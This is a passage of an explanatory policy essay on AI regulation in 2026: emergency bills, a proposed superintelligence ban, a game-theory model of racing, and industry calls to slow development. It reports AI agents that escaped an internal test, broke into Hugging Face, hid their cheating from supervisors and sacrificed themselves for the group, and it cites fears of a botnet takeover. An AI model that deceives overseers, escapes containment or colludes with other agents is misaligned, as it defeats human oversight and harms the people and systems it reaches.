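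One success is also weak evidence of how often disasters produce good laws. The 1938 act did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Congress added that requirement only in 1962, after another disaster in which thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

### Drafting laws before the next shock

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and thinks AI could well lead to total disaster, advises people to write the next laws now, before the next shock. That shock could be another break-in that interrupts services ordinary people use, an attack that disables critical infrastructure, or even a pandemic caused by AI. Wiblin thinks people could then be 10 or 100 times more willing to act than they are today, and wants excellent legislation drafted while there is still time to think.

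The case for this is strong even if his multiplier is a guess. Legislators under pressure use whatever text is available, as the Kill Switch Act suggests, and a good draft takes months. Some provisions are justified even without a disaster. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report an event if it is surprising, reveals dangerous capabilities or exposes a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. They would also give officials the power to investigate and to adjust the rules as they learn. Existing state laws require reports to include little more than the incident's date and a short summary.

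SB 1047 is an awkward example for people who oppose legislating early, because critics called the dangers it addressed hypothetical in 2024, before the July incident. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it would have started work on audits and on preventing loss of control. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

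People commonly worry that laws written in anger will be crude. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough shock, voters and politicians may want to interfere with AI companies for its own sake, and that most legislators in the debate will know much less about the subject than those working on it now. There are already small signs of this lack of knowledge. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July, although the agents had escaped from an internal test. An official who relies on that account may write rules that cover releases but not testing.

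A law can also be symbolic. For example, requiring a shutdown button does little when a developer hasn't noticed that its system is misbehaving, and nothing about stolen copies. The requirement would be more useful alongside a duty to monitor tests.

Emergency laws can also expand state power and outlast the emergency. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within about six weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought earlier. In that case, preparation helped people who wanted the government to have more power. The Kill Switch Act has some protections against misuse, since orders must be proportionate and companies can go to a federal appeals court. But a company's request for reconsideration does not suspend an order, and the department could write a new rule that widens the definition of who is covered.

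Expiry dates help somewhat, though Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers several times. Publishing drafts well before a crisis may help more, because civil liberties groups and AI companies would have months to find flaws instead of the few days they are likely to get after a disaster.

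## The campaign to ban superintelligence

Most of the bills that followed the break-in would let companies keep building more capable models, as long as they reported accidents and could shut the models down. Other campaigners want the law to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. They began in 2023 by asking for a six-month pause, and by September 2026 they had a bill in Congress that would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

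### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that month.

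Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which was easy because it required no specific action from them.

The Future of Life Institute again made a firm demand in October 2025, when its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The 2023 letter had specified how many months a pause should last and what size of model it should cover. The new statement set no end date, so the ban could be permanent, and it left open who would judge whether scientists agreed. That vagueness probably helped it attract supporters who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist,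 and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

| Date | Action | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | More than 1,000 signatures at first, over 30,000 eventually |
| June 2025 | Protest at Google DeepMind, London | About 60 people |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | More than 800 public figures at launch, over 100,000 signatures by the end of the year |
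| February 2026 | March through King's Cross, London | A couple of hundred people |
| March 2026 | "Stop the AI Race" protest, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but the 61% it cites from that poll said only that AI poses risks to humanity, and a person can believe that and still oppose a ban.

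The signatures have not led to large protests. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises legal demonstrations in several countries. Supporters of an international ban have promised to march on Washington once 100,000 people pledge to join them, but in 2026 one campaigner counted little more than 1,000 pledges. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* partly blames hedged demands. The San Francisco protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause on much the same condition, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A demand that an executive can nearly accept may be sensible, but it is hard to condense into a slogan.

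### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's offices in February 2026. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) treats Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. They introduced the full text on 23 September. It would work as follows:

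1. Nobody may develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence. The term covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and also any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
2. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once. It may resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).
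3. After the pause, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.
4. The department may order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.
5. Company decision-makers, and people acting on their own, face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. A company can forfeit assets and intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and can also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means that it must dissolve.
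6. The department must work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The policy also includes export controls.

The threshold for the pause is the same as the European Union's for systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The pause would therefore stop work on many ordinary successors to today's chatbots, though people could keep using existing ones. It might last for years if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, but a president who wanted to end it could quickly fill the posts with people willing to write weak rules.

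The bill is stronger on monitoring than several others. In their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose that the department monitor frontier systems at every stage of their lifecycle. That would include internal tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, which the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence faced long odds in the Republican Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and was still in committee that autumn. The two sponsors said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both, so the sponsors can reintroduce the bill in January with friendlier committee chairs. But Trump,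 who has promised to encourage superintelligence, can still veto it.

### Whether existing models would be illegal

The sponsors changed their definition in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Many models on sale arguably met that description. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model might count as artificial general intelligence. The version of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

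This sets a higher bar, but the sponsors do not specify in their summaries which humans they mean. Suppose officials listed 100 kinds of mental work, and a model beat the typical adult at 80 of them and the leading specialists at 30. The model would count as a superintelligence if compared with the typical adult, but would be legal if compared with the specialists. The result would also depend on how officials drew up the list, since they could count mathematics as one domain or as twenty.

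The other half of the definition, about disempowering humanity, avoids this difficulty but creates a worse one, because nobody can safely test directly whether a system has that capability. Officials would have to rely on smaller tests, such as whether a model can copy itself, break into networks or deceive an evaluator, and then judge what it could do with those skills combined.

Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The sponsors do say in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans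 and modifying their own functions. OpenAI's escaped agents showed at least one of these traits, deception, when they tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. However, Stan reports that the section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and the sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If the bill works that way, a developer could repair a deceptive model instead of destroying it. Developers could face prison, so they would want to know which reading a court would adopt.

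The department would interpret the definition first, with advice from a board of AI experts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence, defends leaving the interpretation to experts. Under American drug law, officials similarly add new substances to the controlled list after a scientific review. Congress could not name every dangerous molecule in advance, nor every dangerous AI capability. An expert body could also update its tests as models change, whereas a fixed number in a statute goes out of date.

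The analogy is limited because a chemist can show that a powder contains a listed substance, but AI researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone a test for it. Courts could also limit the ban. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, though Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to fill in details. Judges may also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Limiting prison to reckless violations reduces that risk, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that somebody knowingly disregarded a serious danger. Requiring the department to publish its tests and list of domains before anyone could be prosecuted would help more. The experts advise officials appointed by the president, so the same statute could impose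 a near-total ban under one administration and almost no restrictions under the next.

### What radical demands do for moderate ones

A bill this severe might help milder bills even if it never passes, because a movement's extreme wing can make its moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The extreme wing can also discredit the whole movement, which they call a negative radical flank effect.

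Herbert Haines (1984) traced outside donations to the main American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups received much more money as other parts of the movement grew militant, which is consistent with militancy helping the moderates raise money. But the study covers only one movement in one period, and the donors may have been responding to other events, such as segregationist violence.

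Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) used experiments, which deal better with this problem. In two online studies, they told 2,772 people about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and varied how radical another group in the same movement was. The moderates gained support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

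That distinction matters here because the ban campaign combines a radical demand with petitions, marches and an ordinary bill. On this evidence, the demand alone should do little to increase support for moderates, at least among the public.

Britain had a natural test in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Here too, the radical element was the tactic. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth. The study had no unexposed comparison group, because people across the country could hear about the protest.

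None of these studies measured what legislators do, and bargaining with a legislature may work differently. A company that fears a ban might accept audits instead. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the issue seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He could make his own proposals easier to accept by contrasting them with theirs. Some campaigners also say that moderation has gained them little, since companies fought SB 1047 hard even though it would have let them keep building AI.

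Opponents can also use the proposed ban against moderate laws by describing every modest rule as a step towards it. Sacks had already given a similar warning about Trump's voluntary review in May. A published bill with a Department of AI and prison terms makes such a warning more believable. The campaign could therefore help or hurt moderate laws, and campaigners who promise that it will help are claiming much more than the research supports.

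### Allies who fear other things

Sanders had already tried to link the fear of superintelligence to a more popular cause, opposition to data centres. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). People who dislike a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills could support this alongside people who fear extinction. The potential coalition is large. In a poll that the Los Angeles Times cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

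The present movement is much narrower than that. Transformer's reporter found the San Francisco protesters earnest, mostly male and nearly all white, although one 2025 survey had found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Researchers asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and common answers were that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks people who fear extinction will never match the industry's money unless they ally with people angry about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance and children. McCoy has an interest in this conclusion, since McCoy's job is to build such coalitions on the left, but the small size of the protests supports it.

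Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a broad movement to drop extinction from its demands. Demands that rally a crowd may be poor policy, and Leicht thinks a badly run popular campaign could waste the field's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

The allies' demands show why he worries. A town may drop its objections if the developer pays for a new power line or builds in the next county. A union may win limits on replacing staff with AI, but a frontier developer could still use the same AI internally to build its successor. Neither settlement would reduce the risk of losing control. A halt on all new data centres would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but it would also harm hospitals and banks and might send some of the most dangerous work abroad.

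One way to limit this problem is to write the condition for ending a campaign into the bill. The data-centre bill does this in principle, because lower electricity costs would not end the moratorium. But the condition is loose, and a future Congress could declare that a weak law had met it.

A larger movement also has less control over its members. The 20-year-old arrested for the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's house had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. In November 2025, Stop AI, a separate group that blockades OpenAI's offices, expelled one of its founders who, by its account, had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It also warned the police that he might be dangerous. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than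 two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories a proper reaction. Sherman said he regretted the words.

The campaign has strategic as well as moral reasons to reject violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win independence. On average, these campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed group fought for the same cause, and fewer people tended to take part. Those campaigns sought far more than a new law, but the movement to ban superintelligence is very small and also needs to avoid frightening people away.

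### Whether one country's ban could hold

The United States could stop a lot of AI development on its own. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. But China would have no reason to obey an American statute. After the Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

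Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model to test this objection's assumption that racing is always in a country's interest. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants the moratorium. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely scores 1. If its rival does so, it scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states score −*C*. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which the researchers base on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. Racing also makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first.

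When its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if it and its rival make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. The table gives thresholds calculated from this formula and from the corresponding formula for a rival that races.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
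|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 0 | 1.4 |
| Its follower, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other. Above 8.9, each state would pause even without a treaty. A leader who thought catastrophe would kill everyone in the country would surely put *C* above 8.9, which is why the paper claims that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest.

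The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 15% risk figure. A leader who put the risk at 1%, and expected the same speed advantage from racing, would join a rival's pause only if *C* was about 38 or more. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would presumably put the risk lower still. The paper argues that governments increasingly perceive the danger, but most of its evidence on governments comes from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden order that Trump has since revoked.

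A pause is also less strict in the model than in the bill. A state that pauses in the model still has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races, so pausing there amounts to slow and perfectly safe development. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, under which nobody wins. A state might accept slow, safe development but reject a permanent ban, especially if it expects superintelligence to cure diseases or protect it from its enemies.

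The rows for unequal rivals bear most directly on China. If *C* were 2, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the follower would race to take advantage. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion, and it is very close to what the American Enterprise Institute fears. In the model, then, an American pause could be rational for America and still fail to bring China along. In these conditions China joins only when *C* reaches about 3.6. The researchers acknowledge other simplifications. Real states choose repeatedly, more than two of them may be able to compete, and politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest.

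Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, and compares the task to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. Casar rejects the view that a domestic pause must wait for such a treaty. The order matters because an AI treaty would be harder to verify than Reagan's. His inspectors could count missiles, while an American inspector would need access to Chinese data centres to see what was being trained there. Passing an American ban first would at least show China that the United States was serious. If China continued anyway, the ban would delay superintelligence by roughly the time China needed to finish the work alone. Export controls on chips could lengthen that delay but probably not make it permanent.

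## AI company leaders and staff who ask for regulation

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end the frontier developers' main project. In 2026, many leaders and staff at those companies also began asking governments to slow them down, though few wanted a ban. They have seen unreleased models and know where the safeguards are weak, so lawmakers have good reason to listen. But their companies would have to obey the rules they propose, and some of those rules might hurt competitors more.

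### From a staff letter to the chief executives

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. Those who signed asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

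The letter asked for the ability to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But the break-in had already forced the company to pause its training for a time, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

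The requests became more urgent in September. On the 6th, Pachocki argued in his essay *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026), he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds.

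Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped for agreements between American developers and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

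Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His reply fits poorly with the argument, made by sceptics such as Gary Marcus, that warnings of extinction attract investors, because Hubinger was telling investors that his company had no solution to the danger it was helping to create.

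On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

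He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help, and that democratic governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Only Altman made a specific new commitment that day, promising to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), reshared his own proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Trump soon rejected the whole idea.

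### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Less than four weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI had a public dispute over how its staff should deal with an evaluator. On 9 October it announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

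The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, one of the two organisations that had reviewed the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak responded that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

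Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts may be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. The dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53, which protects safety staff who report a danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report one to private evaluators. Evaluators learn a lot from what employees are willing to say, so any law that requires companies to admit evaluators should probably protect those conversations too.

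### The bill that Anthropic circulated in private

While Amodei called for restraint in public, Anthropic was showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and reported on it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic had published in June. Anthropic had previously focused on disclosure laws such as SB 53, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for binding regulation. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* explains, the framework called for mandatory outside tests and an agency that could block models posing unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million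 a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which can escape most of SB 53.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe the draft's main terms:

- Developers would test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
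- Evaluators registered with the department would assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.
- The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
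- No other federal agency could suspend a model.
- The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The draft takes its casualty and damage thresholds from SB 53, which uses them to help decide what a company must assess and report. The draft uses them to decide when a court may stop a model, and the word "imminent" makes them much harder to meet. If evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of helping somebody release a deadly pathogen within two years, the expected death toll could be enormous, but the government might still fail to convince a judge that the harm was imminent.

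Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise already before the House. He thought Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade away important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. He also collected reactions from people who had read the text closely, including Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model and make it very hard for a federal court to do so. The federal judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the bill doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

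Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with going further than its competitors. He liked the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, but objected that the government would register evaluators without licensing them. Developers could then choose the evaluator that offered the least scrutiny at the lowest price. He said the blocking power might be weak because a hostile president could abuse a strong one. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the government had taken its best models off the market for 18 days in June.

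### Anthropic's reply, and the cost of private drafts

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics that weekend in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino wrote that any preemption of state laws should be narrow. He promised to reword the draft so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He explained that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit state regulation.

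He wanted decisions to block a model to go through a court that could act quickly in an emergency but still apply a meaningful standard, and he compared this to existing law on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary in size, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. The two positions are closer than they sound, because American workplace safety law already lets the labour secretary obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI would let officials act quickly and still give companies an early hearing.

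Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, but pointed out that the draft already covered two lessons from the summer. It would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and it would require developers to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the rule on internal use, but objected that the thresholds were so high that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered any of the draft's provisions. That seems right about the court's power to halt a model, but on Cimino's account the break-in would have triggered the reporting requirement, which is stricter than SB 53's.

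Cimino said Anthropic kept the draft private because congressional staff had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and the company wanted their comments before going further. Legislators often rely on outsiders to draft bills. ControlAI, for example, wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence. Keeping a draft private lets a legislator's office explore a compromise without committing to it and lets the drafter correct mistakes without embarrassment.

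But the leak drew better criticism in a weekend than the private process apparently had. Lawyers and campaigners found drafting errors and the one-sided instruction to judges, and Anthropic agreed to change its wording on state laws. If the text had stayed private, legislators might have adopted parts of it without knowing these objections, and the public could not have compared the company's lobbying with its chief executive's essays. Anthropic could have prevented both problems without a leak by publishing the draft when it sent it to Congress, just as California's expert group and the drafters of the European Code of Practice published theirs. It would then have faced attacks from all sides on a text it was still revising.

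### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that differed greatly from the October draft. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Amodei still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted legislation with five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail.

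The first is a duty to assess a frontier model's risks when training begins and when the company starts using the model internally, as well as before release. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this but doubts that any rule could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it normally follows.

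The next measure is mandatory testing by a government agency or by organisations it licenses. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, officials could block a model's release, training or internal use under a defined procedure. This would close the largest gap in the American state laws, none of which lets officials block a model.

The third element puts independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators could inspect offices, systems and internal risk assessments and publish their findings, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has delivered it in full, because companies with trade secrets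 find such openness expensive. The limits on the Hugging Face review showed that the terms of access matter a great deal.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Researchers could use the time to study how the new model behaves.

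Such a wait would delay progress by less than its length, because the company could keep working with its previous model. If each new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the one before, work that takes *W* days with the old model would take *W*/*s* days with the new one. A wait of *W* days therefore delays them by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. The table gives the total delay over six generations.

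| Wait after each model | Total delay if each model speeds research 1.5 times | Total delay if each model speeds research 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 56 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 360 days |

Only the bottom right figure comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Still, the rule has the advantage of slowing a company most when its new model is much better than the old one. The time to study each model would be valuable even if overall progress hardly slowed. A statute would have to define when training ends, or a company could use an almost finished model before the waiting period began.

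The last element would require a model that reached a certain level of capability to meet matching standards of safety and security. Officials could stop its training or deployment if it did not. For example, a model that could hack as well as the best humans might need much stronger protection against theft.

Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every AI rule.

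| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must show a judge that catastrophe is imminent | Officials may block training, use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the government | Need a government licence to test models; others work inside the company |
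| Wait before a model helps to build its successor | None | 60 to 90 days, which a regulator may extend |

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic announced several voluntary steps on the same day. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models now run on computing clusters that few people can access. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

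Anthropic is also testing a waiting period of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this is. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought slowing to 85 was a closer comparison. On the table's assumptions, the 14-day wait would gain a month or two over six generations. Amodei called it a first small step and an experiment, and a longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if no one else waited.

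Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Anthropic's shares rose about 5% on the day the essay appeared, so investors evidently did not expect these steps to cost the company much.

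### OpenAI's proposed limits

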